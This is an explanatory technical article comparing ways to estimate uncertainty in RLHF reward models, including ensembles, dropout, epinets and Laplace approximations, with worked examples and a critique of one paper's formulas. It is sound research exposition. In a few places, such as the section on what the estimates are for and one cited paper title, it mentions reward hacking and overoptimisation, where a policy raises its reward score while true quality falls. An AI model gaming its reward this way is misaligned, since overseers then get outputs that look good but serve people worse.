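# Comparing uncertainty quantification methods for reward models on accuracy and calibration

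## What does it mean for a reward model to be uncertain?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, which is higher for answers that people are likely to prefer. Chatbot developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect human judgements on pairs of answers, train a reward model on those judgements, then train the language model to write answers that score well. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes RLHF as the technique behind ChatGPT's success.

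An ordinary reward model returns only a score, so a 2.0 for an answer much like thousands in the training data looks the same as a 2.0 for an answer unlike any of them. An uncertainty-aware reward model adds a second number that indicates how far to trust the score. Researchers have proposed many ways to compute it, including ensembles, dropout, Bayesian approximations, predicted distributions and conformal intervals. According to *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison from ETH Zurich, most of them tried one method and went straight to an application. The methods do not all measure the same thing, and this has to be sorted out before anyone can say which does best.

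### Learning a score from pairs

Nobody observes a reward. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick one. To get from picks to scores, reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each item a positive strength, and the chance that one item beats another is its own strength divided by the sum of the two. Write each strength as the exponential of a reward, a for answer A and b for answer B, and the formula simplifies:

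P(A beats B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b))) = σ(a − b)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. A reward gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.50, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95.

To build the model, developers take a pretrained language model (the backbone), remove the layer that predicts the next word, and attach a small reward head. The head turns the backbone's final internal vector, the embedding, into one number. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for each pair is −log σ(reward of the preferred answer − reward of the other). The loss is 0.31 when the preferred answer leads by 1.0, 0.69 at a tie, and 1.31 when the preferred answer trails by 1.0, so the pairs that the model ranks wrongly affect training most. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that if the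 head is linear, this training is logistic regression on the difference between two embeddings.

The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 10 to both changes neither the probability nor the loss. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) notes that this constant can differ from prompt to prompt, since annotators only compare answers to the same prompt. A reward of 2.0 is therefore meaningful only relative to the rewards of other answers to the same prompt.

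Shifting both scores in a pair by the same amount is harmless for a single model, but it causes problems when the uncertainty estimate comes from comparing several models. Suppose one reward model scores a pair 2.0 and 1.0, and another scores it 12.0 and 11.0. Both give a probability of 0.73, so they agree on everything they could have learned from the comparison. But their scores for the first answer differ by 10, so a method that measures uncertainty by the spread of scores will report high uncertainty. Eisenstein and colleagues add a small penalty to the loss, the square of the sum of the pair's two rewards, which pulls the average of each pair towards zero. *RewardUQ* uses the same penalty for its ensembles and warns that practitioners often overlook it.

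### A near-tie, a noisy label and a gap in knowledge

A predicted probability near one half is a forecast of which answer an annotator will pick, but it doesn't show how well founded that forecast is. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, borrow the example of a weather forecaster, who can be very sure that the chance of rain is 50% or can give 20% as a best guess from little data. They also compare a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili would give even odds in both cases, but a dictionary would remove only the uncertainty about the word.

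Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome, as with a coin flip. In preference data, it arises because annotators differ in taste, have lapses of attention, or compare responses that are about equally good. More labels of the same kind give a more exact estimate of how annotators split between two responses, but they don't remove the split. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited training data, and more data could reduce it.

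The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on which features the model is given. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes of points that overlap on one feature but separate cleanly when a second is added. With preferences, the missing feature may be the annotator. If half the annotators like short answers and half like long ones, the label is random for a model given only the prompt and the answers, but close to predictable for a model also given the annotator's identity.

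Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, derived the standard way to split the total. *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization* (2020) writes out the version for a yes-or-no label, which is the one that preferences need. Imagine a collection of models, all plausible given the training data, each with its own probability p that A beats B. Then

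variance of the label = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

The average of p(1 − p) across the models is the aleatoric part of the label's variance, the noise that would remain even if we knew which model was right. The variance of p is the epistemic part, which comes from disagreement between the models. If ten models all give 0.5, the label's variance is 0.25, all of it aleatoric. If five give 0.9 and the other five give 0.1, the average prediction is still 0.5 and the total variance is still 0.25, but the aleatoric part is 0.09 and the epistemic part is 0.16. The average prediction alone therefore can't distinguish a pair that the models agree is a toss-up from a pair they disagree about.

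Depeweg and colleagues give a second decomposition, which uses entropy instead of variance. Its epistemic part is the mutual information between the label and the model's parameters, which is how much observing the label is expected to reduce uncertainty about those parameters.

The main families of methods aim at different parts of this sum:

| Kind of method | Source of the second number | Part it targets |
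|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Disagreement among several reward models or heads | Epistemic |
| MC dropout | Spread over repeated runs with random units switched off | Epistemic |
| Bayesian (Laplace approximation) | Width of a distribution over the model's weights | Epistemic |
| Distributional | A predicted spread of rewards for each answer | Aleatoric |
| Reward margin | Closeness of the predicted probability to one half | No separation |
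| Conformal | Interval width tuned on held-out data to reach a chosen coverage | No separation |

*Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) models only aleatoric uncertainty. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) models both kinds, using a random latent variable for the aleatoric part and random weights in the last layer for the epistemic part.

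Papers do not always use the terms "epistemic" and "aleatoric" in a way that matches the decomposition. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025), which concerns models that grade single steps of reasoning, uses the spread of an ensemble as epistemic uncertainty and the entropy of one model's own prediction as aleatoric uncertainty. The ensemble measure fits the decomposition, but the entropy measure works only if the model's probability is about right. If a model has learned nothing about an input and predicts 0.5, this method would assign the input the maximum aleatoric uncertainty, even if its label is not noisy.

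*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) presents a distributional method for detecting both kinds of uncertainty. The paper tests the method by flipping preference labels in the training data, to imitate label noise, and by feeding it data from outside the training distribution, to imitate ignorance. This is a reasonable check that the uncertainty estimate responds to both problems, but a single number that rises in both tests doesn't tell the user which problem is present.

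### Is the noise in the label or in the reward?

Uncertainty quantification methods for reward models use one of two statistical models. *RewardUQ* adopts the more common one, in which each answer has a fixed true reward and only the annotator's choice is random. The annotator prefers an answer with reward a to one with reward b with probability σ(a − b). All aleatoric uncertainty therefore comes from the annotator's choice, and any uncertainty about the reward itself is epistemic by construction. This is why *RewardUQ* can treat its reward intervals as measures of epistemic uncertainty alone.

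Another approach treats the reward itself as random. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan et al., 2024) argues that preferences vary between people, and within one person by mood and context, so its model predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each answer's reward. *RewardUQ* shows that averaging over this noise flattens the sigmoid that turns reward differences into preference probabilities. If answers A and B have mean rewards of 2.0 and 1.0, A wins with probability 0.73 when there is no noise, but about 0.62 when each reward has a standard deviation of 2. As the noise grows, the probability approaches one half whatever the means are.

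The trouble is that a fixed-reward model with a gap of 0.49 also predicts 0.62. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove a general result of this sort for the Gaussian model that goes back to Thurstone in 1927, where

P(A beats B) = Φ((a − b) / √(s² + t²))

with s and t the standard deviations of the two rewards and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. Triple a, b, s and t together and the factor cancels. Comparisons alone therefore cannot fix the scale of the rewards and their noise. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for a Bradley-Terry model whose noise level varies by prompt: the labels reveal only the reward gap divided by the noise, and the hidden factor can be different for every prompt. "Slightly better, judged consistently" and "much better, judged erratically"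 produce the same data.

Extra information can solve this problem. Fang and colleagues give each answer two coarse labels, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and whether it exceeds a high one. These give two equations for two unknowns, the mean and the standard deviation. In their experiments, the labels come from other reward models or from language models acting as judges, so the learned scale is only as good as those models. Lou and colleagues train on numerical ratings of attributes such as helpfulness, which already have a scale.

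The fixed-reward assumption also limits how a model can represent disagreement among annotators. As Fang and colleagues observe, the model can do so only by shrinking the gap between the rewards. Two equally dull answers therefore get the same near-zero margin as two answers that split annotators into opposed camps. Many pipelines hide the split even earlier by reducing several votes to one majority label, although in datasets with several annotators per pair, the votes are divided on a substantial fraction of comparisons. *RewardUQ* accepts this limitation and leaves mean-and-variance models out of its experiments, so its results apply to epistemic estimates under the fixed-reward assumption.

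### From reward intervals to probability bounds

Most of the methods in such comparisons report a reward r and an uncertainty u for each answer. These give an interval from r − βu to r + βu, where β, the interval multiplier, is a positive number that the user chooses. A reward means nothing alone, so *RewardUQ* uses the intervals for two answers, A and B, to bound the probability that A is preferred to B. It calculates the lower bound from the lowest reward in A's interval and the highest in B's, and the upper bound from the highest reward in A's interval and the lowest in B's.

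If the rewards are 2.0 for A and 1.0 for B, each plus or minus 0.3, the intervals are 1.7 to 2.3 and 0.7 to 1.3.

- Point prediction: σ(2.0 − 1.0) = σ(1.0) = 0.73
- Lower bound: σ(1.7 − 1.3) = σ(0.4) = 0.60
- Upper bound: σ(2.3 − 0.7) = σ(1.6) = 0.83

The bounds sit unevenly around 0.73 because the sigmoid flattens as it nears 1.

*RewardUQ* calls a prediction confident when the two intervals do not overlap. For the answer with the higher reward, this is the same condition as a lower bound above one half. The lower bound is the sigmoid of the bottom of A's interval minus the top of B's. It exceeds one half exactly when that difference is positive, which means A's interval lies wholly above B's. Widening both intervals to plus or minus 0.6 makes them overlap, because A's then runs from 1.4 to 2.6 and B's from 0.4 to 1.6. The bounds become 0.45 and 0.90.

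"Confident" here means confident about which answer ranks higher. If the true probability that an annotator prefers A to B is 0.60, A is the better answer under the model, but annotators will still pick B four times in ten.

The conversion is also conservative, sometimes unnecessarily, because it allows the errors in the two scores to run in opposite directions. Suppose one model scores the two responses 2.3 and 1.3, and another scores them 1.7 and 0.7. The narrowest intervals that cover these scores are the ones in the example, with probability bounds of 0.60 and 0.83, yet both models give the same probability, 0.73. The models differ only by a shift that applies equally to both responses, and it cancels when the scores are subtracted. Measuring uncertainty on the pair directly avoids this problem. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) uses the variance of the ensemble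 members' preference probabilities, and Liu and colleagues list the posterior variance of the reward difference among the common scores for selecting comparisons.

### What the estimates are for

Uncertainty estimates have two main uses. The first is selecting comparisons for people to label. Human labels are expensive, so active learning requests them for the pairs expected to teach the model most. Depeweg and colleagues show that this expected gain equals the epistemic part of the entropy decomposition. A method that selects every pair with a predicted probability near one half will therefore waste money on pairs that stay near one half however many labels are collected. The second use is in training the language model against the reward model. Developers can subtract a penalty from uncertain rewards or discard the uncertain answers, in the hope of limiting overoptimisation, where the reward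 score keeps rising while true quality falls. The distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty matters less to Lou and colleagues here. They concede that the two are hard to tell apart and filter out answers with high uncertainty of either kind.

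## How do ensembles and dropout estimate uncertainty?

An ensemble is a set of reward models that learn the same task but differ in some random detail of their training, such as the order of the data. The models should give similar scores to answers like those in the training data, because they all learned from the same labels. Their scores can differ more on unfamiliar answers, and this spread is used as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Dropout produces a similar spread from a single model by scoring the same answer several times with different random parts of the model switched off.

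Suppose K members give the same answer the rewards r₁ to r_K. *RewardUQ* takes their mean as the reward r and their sample standard deviation as the uncertainty u:

r = (r₁ + … + r_K) / K

u = √( [(r₁ − r)² + … + (r_K − r)²] / (K − 1) )

If five ensemble members score an answer 0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.5, their mean r is 1.2 and their standard deviation u is 0.22. *RewardUQ* uses an interval multiplier β of 2 for head ensembles and dropout, which gives an interval from 0.75 to 1.65 here.

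Adding members makes u less noisy but does not shrink it, because u measures how far a typical member lies from the mean. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a standard deviation computed from five members has a typical error of about 35%, compared with 16% for 20 members and 7% for 100. This is a good reason to reduce the compute each member needs, usually by sharing more of the backbone.

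| Method | What training changes | Why the scores differ | Cost of K scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ensemble | K whole models | Random seeds, sometimes resampled data or separate pretraining | K models in memory, K full passes |
| LoRA ensemble | K small adapters, each with a linear head | Random initial weights | One backbone in memory, but about K passes of computation |
| Head ensemble | K small heads | Random initial weights | One backbone pass, then K small heads |
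| MC dropout with DPO | One whole language model | Random masks at scoring time | One trained model and its reference model, with the output layer run K times |

### Separately fine-tuned models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, fine-tuned five copies of one pretrained language model on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed. The seed determined the initial weights of the reward head and the order of the training examples, so all five backbones started with the same pretrained weights. The models were small by current standards, with 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters.

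Bootstrapping makes ensemble members differ more by training each one on its own random sample of the training pairs, drawn with replacement. A sample as large as the original dataset leaves out about 37% of the distinct pairs. *RewardUQ* lists Lou and colleagues and *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* among the works that used bootstrapping. Coste and colleagues gave every member all the data, arguing that training on less raises the validation loss and hurts performance.

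Eisenstein and colleagues introduced differences earlier, during pretraining. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the seed, which controls the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. From these they could build ensembles of five whose members differed in pretraining, and others whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Few developers could afford to pretrain a large model five times just to get an uncertainty estimate.

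Even without separate pretraining, full ensembles need a lot of memory and compute. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, report that one reward model built on Google's Gemma-2B takes up 9.34 GB, so ten take roughly 90 GB. All ten must also score each answer, and reinforcement learning produces new answers at every step.

### LoRA adapter ensembles

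Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a model's weight matrices and adds the product of two thin matrices to each chosen one. A 2,048 by 2,048 matrix holds about 4.2 million numbers. A rank-16 adapter for it consists of a 2,048 by 16 matrix and a 16 by 2,048 matrix, which together hold 65,536 numbers, or 1.6% as many. *RewardUQ*'s LoRA ensemble has eight rank-16 adapters, each with its own linear reward head. The adapters act inside the backbone, so each ensemble member computes its own embedding of the answer.

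*Soft Specialists* (2026) explains that LoRA ensembles of language models save memory by keeping only one copy of the large model. The extra memory grows with the number of members times the LoRA rank. A program can copy each batch of examples once per member and run all the copies in parallel, or in chunks if memory is short.

The saving in computation is much smaller. An adapter in an early layer changes the input to every later layer, so each ensemble member still has to process the batch separately through the rest of the network. *RewardUQ* tested its LoRA ensemble only on backbones of up to 4 billion parameters because of the compute required, but tested the methods with a frozen backbone on models of up to 32 billion.

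### Small heads on a frozen backbone

If the ensemble members share a frozen backbone, each answer has a single embedding, and the members differ only in how they map it to a reward. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, therefore run the language model over the data once, store the embeddings, and use them to train an ensemble of small networks with a few million parameters each. According to the paper, this makes backbones with dozens or hundreds of billions of parameters usable on a single GPU.

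*RewardUQ* uses 20 heads, each a network with two layers of 128 units. With an embedding of 1,024 numbers, each head has about 148,000 weights, for a total of about 3 million. Every head trains on the same data, so the differences between them come from their random initial weights.

Banerjee and colleagues combine full fine-tuning with a head ensemble. They first fine-tune the whole Gemma model with one linear head, stopping when the loss reaches 0.3. They then attach nine more linear heads, freeze the backbone and train only the heads. The ten heads have 20,480 weights in total, and the ensemble still takes up about 9.34 GB. The training loss is the sum of the ten heads' losses. No head's weights appear in another head's loss, so minimising the sum trains each head independently.

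Linear heads can differ less than heads with hidden layers. Training a linear head on fixed embeddings is logistic regression, whose convex loss has no separate local minima for different heads to reach. Heads can still disagree if training stops early, or in directions that the data do not cover. The gradient of the loss is a combination of embedding differences between preferred and rejected answers, so under plain gradient descent a head keeps its random initial value along any direction in which no training pair differs. If a new answer's embedding has a large component in that direction, the heads will give it different scores, and this disagreement correctly signals epistemic uncertainty.

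The heads share a backbone, so if its embedding leaves out something that matters for quality, none of them can recover it, and they may all give the same wrong score.

### The training loss and its two penalties

*RewardUQ* trains its head ensemble and its LoRA ensemble with the same loss, averaged over the members. For member k, with d trainable parameters θ_k and n training pairs, it is

loss_k = cross-entropy_k + (λ/d) · ‖θ_k − θ_k,start‖² + (γ/n) · Σ [r_k(preferred) + r_k(rejected)]²

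The cross-entropy is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, which fits the member to the labels.

The λ term, the diversity penalty, is the squared distance between a member's current parameters and its own random starting point, divided by d so that it doesn't grow with the size of the network. When the labels are informative, the cross-entropy outweighs the penalty and the members converge on similar scores. Otherwise, the penalty keeps each member near its own starting point, so their scores stay different. Ordinary weight decay would reduce this diversity because it pulls every member towards the same point, zero.

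*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari et al., 2024) uses a similar penalty and gives it a Bayesian interpretation. It treats a network with random initial weights as a sample from a prior distribution over reward functions, so staying near the initial weights means staying near the prior. It also divides the penalty's strength by the number of comparisons collected so far, so the prior counts for less as evidence accumulates.

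The γ term is Eisenstein and colleagues' centring penalty, which limits the arbitrary constant, or offset, that each member can add to its rewards. Three members scoring answers A and B show how much false doubt these offsets can cause:

| | Reward for A | Reward for B | Difference | Probability that A wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Member 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Member 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.73 |
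| Mean | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The members agree completely about the comparison, yet each reward has a standard deviation of 1, entirely because the members have different offsets, which don't affect any prediction. With β = 1, the interval for A runs from 1 to 3 and the interval for B from 0 to 2. These overlap, so *RewardUQ*'s rule classes the prediction as unconfident, with probability bounds of 0.27 and 0.95. With β = 2, the bounds widen to 0.05 and 0.99.

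The sums of the three pairs are 1, 3 and 5, so they contribute 1, 9 and 25 to the centring penalty. Subtracting half of each member's sum from both of its rewards brings the penalty to zero, and all three members then score the pair (0.5, −0.5). The cross-entropy is unchanged, the standard deviations fall to zero, and the intervals no longer overlap.

The penalty has to be weak, because pairs differ in overall quality. Suppose annotators compared an excellent answer with a good one, and a poor answer with a terrible one, all for the same prompt. If the penalty made each pair's scores average exactly zero, the poor answer would score above the good one.

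*RewardUQ* calls centring crucial, but its tuning results are less clear-cut. The search covered γ values of 0, 0.01 and 0.1 and λ values of 0, 0.1 and 1 for head ensembles on ten backbones. The best setting used only the diversity penalty on three backbones, only the centring penalty on two, and both on the other five. One possible reason is that the diversity penalty also limits offsets. The cross-entropy doesn't depend on the offset, so a head that stays close to a small random initialisation may not drift far from zero.

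Measures of disagreement about the pair don't need centring. One method that Dwaracherla and colleagues test uses the variance of the members' preference probabilities, and Melo and colleagues use the mutual information from the entropy decomposition. Both measures are exactly zero for the three members above.

These pairwise measures are suited to choosing which comparisons to label, but they do not give the uncertainty of a single answer's reward. Coste and colleagues need that uncertainty because they either subtract a multiple of the ensemble's variance from each answer's mean reward or use the lowest reward that any member gives. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that a minimum or median across members is meaningless if each member has a different zero point. Reward models that learn from ratings of single answers don't have this problem, because the ratings fix the zero point.

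### Dropout on a model trained by DPO

Dropout sets randomly chosen units of a network to zero at each training step so that the network does not depend on any one of them. Developers normally turn it off after training, but Monte Carlo (MC) dropout leaves it on. Scoring the same answer K times, with a different random set of units zeroed each time, gives K rewards. As in an ensemble, their mean estimates the reward and their standard deviation estimates the uncertainty.

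*RewardUQ* applies MC dropout to a language model trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which dispenses with the reward head. DPO fine-tunes a language model directly on preference pairs, and measures its progress against a frozen reference model. The reward is implicit in how much more likely the answer has become:

r(x, y) = c · log[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + c · log Z(x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the trained model gives answer y to prompt x, π_ref(y | x) is that probability for the reference model, and c is a positive constant that controls how close the trained model stays to the reference model. Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we compare two answers to that prompt.

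Suppose training raises the log-probability of answer A from −50 to −40 and lowers that of answer B from −45 to −46. With c = 0.1, and leaving out the shared term, the implicit rewards are 1.0 and −0.1. The gap of 1.1 gives A a 75% chance of being preferred over B. The reward depends only on the change in log-probability, so it doesn't matter that B was more likely before training.

The dropout layer sits between the final embedding and the layer that turns it into token probabilities. During training, *RewardUQ* draws a new mask for each pair and applies it to both answers. To score an answer, it draws 20 masks. Each mask changes the probabilities the model gives the answer's tokens, and therefore the implicit reward.

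This method trains only one model, but DPO as *RewardUQ* implements it updates the whole network, which takes far more compute than training heads on stored embeddings. The masks do not affect the layers below the dropout, so all 20 can in principle share one backbone pass. The output layer must still run separately for each mask on every token, and the reference model also needs a pass. *RewardUQ* limited this method to models of at most 4 billion parameters, as it did the LoRA ensemble.

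The DPO loss has no centring term either. A dropout mask that lowers the log-probabilities of both answers by the same amount doesn't change the comparison between them, but it increases the standard deviation of each reward.

### The dispute over dropout as a Bayesian method

In Bayesian statistics, the posterior is the distribution over a model's weights given the training data. Computing it exactly is infeasible for a neural network. *Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks with Bernoulli Approximate Variational Inference* (2015) argues that dropout already approximates it. The paper uses a simple family of distributions in which each layer's weights are a fixed matrix with random units switched off. Sampling from such a distribution is the same as applying dropout to the layer. Training with dropout therefore fits the approximation to the data, and averaging predictions over random dropout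 masks amounts to averaging over the approximate posterior.

*Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (2021) objects to the shape of this approximation. With two weights that can each be on or off, dropout puts all its probability on four separate points, even when the true posterior is a single smooth hump. The paper also objects that the dropout rate, which controls the distribution, is arbitrary. It argues that dropout uses a single best estimate for the weights and draws the masks from a prior that the data never update.

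The dropout rate affects the size of the uncertainty estimate. Suppose one unit contributes 2 to the reward, with the usual rescaling to keep the average at 2. With a dropout rate of 0.1, the standard deviation of its contribution is 2 × √(0.1/0.9) = 0.67. With a rate of 0.01, it is 0.20. If a million more comparisons leave the fitted contribution at 2, the standard deviation at each rate stays the same, even though epistemic uncertainty should have shrunk.

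*Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) cites work on both sides and notes that the dropout approximation can be very poor. Some of the same criticism applies to ensembles. Melo and colleagues treat an ensemble as a posterior made of K isolated points, which is also a crude approximation. But each point comes from its own training run, and more data can bring the points closer together.

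*RewardUQ* tunes the dropout rate, choosing among 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 by calibration and ranking score on held-out comparisons. Tuning the rate this way can give useful intervals whether or not dropout is Bayesian, at least on data like the validation set. The selected rate was 0.1 for four of the six backbones and 0.05 for the other two. Since 0.1 was the highest rate tested, a higher one might have done better.

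### Epistemic neural networks

An epistemic neural network takes an extra input, the epistemic index z, drawn at random from a fixed distribution. A reward model of this kind can give the same prompt and answer different rewards for different values of z, and the variation represents epistemic uncertainty. The definition is broad enough to include ordinary ensembles, where z is a number from 1 to K that picks one of the K members, and MC dropout, where z is the dropout mask.

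The cheaper design that Osband and colleagues propose is the epinet, a small network attached to a large one:

output(x, z) = base(x) + learned(features of x, z) + prior(features of x, z)

Here z is a vector of random Gaussian numbers. The features come from inside the base network, typically its last hidden layer, and a "stop gradient" prevents the epinet's training from altering them. The prior part has random weights that never change. The learned part starts close to zero, so at first nearly all the variation with z comes from the prior part.

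During training, the learned part then comes to cancel that variation on inputs where the labels determine the answer. If the prior part adds 0.8 to some familiar input for one value of z and subtracts 0.5 for another, the learned part has to output roughly −0.8 and +0.5. On unfamiliar inputs, the two parts need not cancel, so the output still varies with z. The large network runs only once per input, no matter how many values of z the program tries. On the ImageNet image-classification benchmark, an epinet made better joint predictions of several labels than an ensemble of 100 networks, while using fewer parameters in total than two of those networks.

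Dwaracherla and colleagues brought the idea to reward models in 2024, using frozen embeddings from Google's Gemini Nano language model. They describe the reward model as an epistemic neural network and average its loss over random values of z. However, the network consisted of ten separate heads, each with two hidden layers of 128 units, and z was a number from 1 to 10 that selected one of them. This is a head ensemble with a diversity penalty, very close to the one in *RewardUQ*, so the results are evidence about head ensembles and do not test the epinet. The researchers call the design particularly simple and say that other architectures offer a better balance between computation and quality.

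*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) extended the design to a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. The reward model has a main head and 100 ensemble members. Each member adds the output of a fixed random prior network to that of a trainable "differential" network, so the ensemble keeps the epinet's prior but not its shared learned part. The main head and the backbone train together on each batch of comparisons. The 100 differential networks then train on the same batch with the backbone frozen, so the embedding can improve without 100 separate updates to the backbone. To choose which two answers to show an annotator, Asghari and colleagues sample 16 answers to a prompt and pick the pair whose preference probability varies most across the 100 members.

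## How do Bayesian, distributional and conformal methods estimate uncertainty?

Unlike ensembles, Bayesian methods need only one trained model. They calculate how far the model's weights could change before it fit the labels noticeably worse. Distributional methods train the model to output a range of plausible rewards instead of a single number. Conformal methods leave the model unchanged and use held-out answers to set the width of its intervals.

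### A Gaussian around the best-fit weights

The simplest Bayesian reward model puts one linear head on a frozen backbone. The reward is r = θᵀz, where z is the answer's embedding and θ is the head's vector of weights. *RewardUQ* includes this method in its comparison. Before any labels arrive, the method assumes that each weight comes from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1/τ. Bayes' rule multiplies this prior by the probability of the observed labels, and the negative logarithm of the product is, up to a constant,

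J(θ) = Σ −log σ(θᵀdᵢ) + (τ/2)‖θ‖²

Here dᵢ is the embedding of the preferred answer in pair i minus the embedding of the rejected answer. The first term is the cross-entropy loss, summed over the training pairs, and the second penalises large weights. The best-fit weights θ* minimise J.

If J rises steeply as θ moves away from θ* in some direction, the labels determine the weights well in that direction. If J stays nearly flat, many other weights would fit almost as well. The Laplace approximation captures this with the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of J at θ*, and treats J as quadratic nearby:

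J(θ) ≈ J(θ*) + ½(θ − θ*)ᵀH(θ − θ*)

The posterior is proportional to exp(−J), and the exponential of a negative quadratic is a Gaussian. The approximate posterior therefore has mean θ* and covariance H⁻¹. For Bradley-Terry labels, differentiating J twice gives

H = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) dᵢdᵢᵀ + τI

where pᵢ is the fitted model's probability for the observed label in pair i. An answer's reward is a linear function of the weights, so it is Gaussian too, with mean θ*ᵀz and standard deviation

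u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z)

Suppose a model has two features, and H has 100 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. An answer with embedding (1, 0) has u = √(1/100) = 0.1, and one with embedding (0, 1) has u = √(1/4) = 0.5. The second value is larger because the training pairs often differed in the first feature but rarely in the second, which leaves the second feature's weight less certain. Four times as many pairs of the same kind would roughly halve both values of u. Uncertainty estimates from dropout at a fixed rate would not necessarily shrink this way.

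The formula gives the uncertainty of a single answer's reward, which can be far larger than the uncertainty of the reward gap between two answers. Suppose answer A has embedding (1, 1) and answer B has (0, 1). Their separate uncertainties are 0.51 and 0.50, but the uncertainty of the gap is only 0.1, because they share the second feature and it cancels when we subtract. A feature that depends only on the prompt always cancels, so it never appears in any dᵢ and only the prior limits its weight. Such features inflate the uncertainty of single answers, much as arbitrary offsets inflate an ensemble's spread. Applying the formula to the difference between the two embeddings removes this inflation, but *RewardUQ* applies the formula to each answer separately.

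*RewardUQ* also prints inconsistent formulas for this head. The weights minimise the average loss per pair plus (λ/2)‖θ‖², which for n pairs is equivalent to minimising the summed loss with τ = nλ. However, the printed Hessian sums over the pairs and adds only λ. With the roughly 62,000 training pairs of the UltraFeedback dataset and λ = 0.01, the fit corresponds to τ = 620 and the uncertainty formula to τ = 0.01. For an embedding of length 1 in a direction that no pair covers, u would be 10 under the printed formula and 0.04 under the prior that the fit implies. If the code follows the printed formulas, this inconsistency strongly affects the reported uncertainty in rarely seen directions.

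### What the missing weights cost

The factor pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) in the Hessian weights each pair. The weight is largest, at 1/4, when the model assigns both labels equal probability, and it approaches zero as pᵢ approaches 0 or 1. A comparison with a nearly certain outcome gives little information about the exact size of the reward gap, because a somewhat larger or smaller gap would have produced the same outcome.

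*RewardUQ* sets all these weights to 1, following an active-learning method by Das and colleagues. The correct weights depend on θ, so an active learner would have to recompute the whole sum each time new labels change θ. With fixed weights, it only adds one term for each new pair. But *RewardUQ* trains each head once on a fixed dataset, so using the correct weights would require one extra pass over the stored embeddings.

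Since no weight exceeds 1/4, dropping them makes the data term at least four times as large. Where that term dominates the prior, u falls by half or more. The table shows three cases, leaving out the prior and assuming that each pair differs by one unit in the given direction:

| Training pairs in this direction | Model's probability for the label | H with weights | u with weights | H without | u without |
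|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.50 | 100 | 0.10 | 400 | 0.05 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 4 | 0.50 | 16 | 0.25 |
| 400 | 0.99 | 4 | 0.50 | 400 | 0.05 |

In the first two rows, the unweighted formula halves u, and doubling the interval multiplier β would correct this. In the third row, the 400 easy comparisons carry about as much information as 16 toss-ups. The unweighted formula treats them like 400 toss-ups and gives a tenth of the correct uncertainty, so no single β can correct all three rows.

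The choice of β narrows the intervals further. *RewardUQ* sets β to 0.5 for the Bayesian head and 2 for head ensembles and dropout, and its listed searches cover the learning rate and λ but not β. Where the data term dominates, the uncertainty is already at most half a posterior standard deviation. Multiplying it by 0.5 gives an interval that extends at most a quarter of a standard deviation on each side, a range that contains about 20% of a Gaussian's probability. Such intervals may still do well on held-out comparisons, but they are not the 95% intervals a reader might expect from a Bayesian method.

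### Laplace on LoRA adapters

An uncertainty estimate from a linear head covers only how to weight the features in a frozen embedding. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) instead applies the Laplace approximation to the weights of a LoRA adapter, so the estimate also includes uncertainty about how the backbone should process the text. The method fine-tunes the adapter as usual, then computes a Gaussian centred on the resulting weights. It requires no second model and no change to training.

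The reward is no longer a linear function of the weights, so a Gaussian over the weights doesn't directly give a Gaussian over the reward. The method gets around this by linearising the network. If g is the gradient of an answer's reward with respect to the adapter weights, then

r(θ) ≈ r(θ*) + gᵀ(θ − θ*)

and the standard deviation of the reward is √(gᵀH⁻¹g). This is the linear head's formula with g in place of z. For a linear head the two are the same thing, because the gradient of θᵀz is z. One could also sample weights from the Gaussian and run the network with each sample, but Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which the linearised version usually predicts better.

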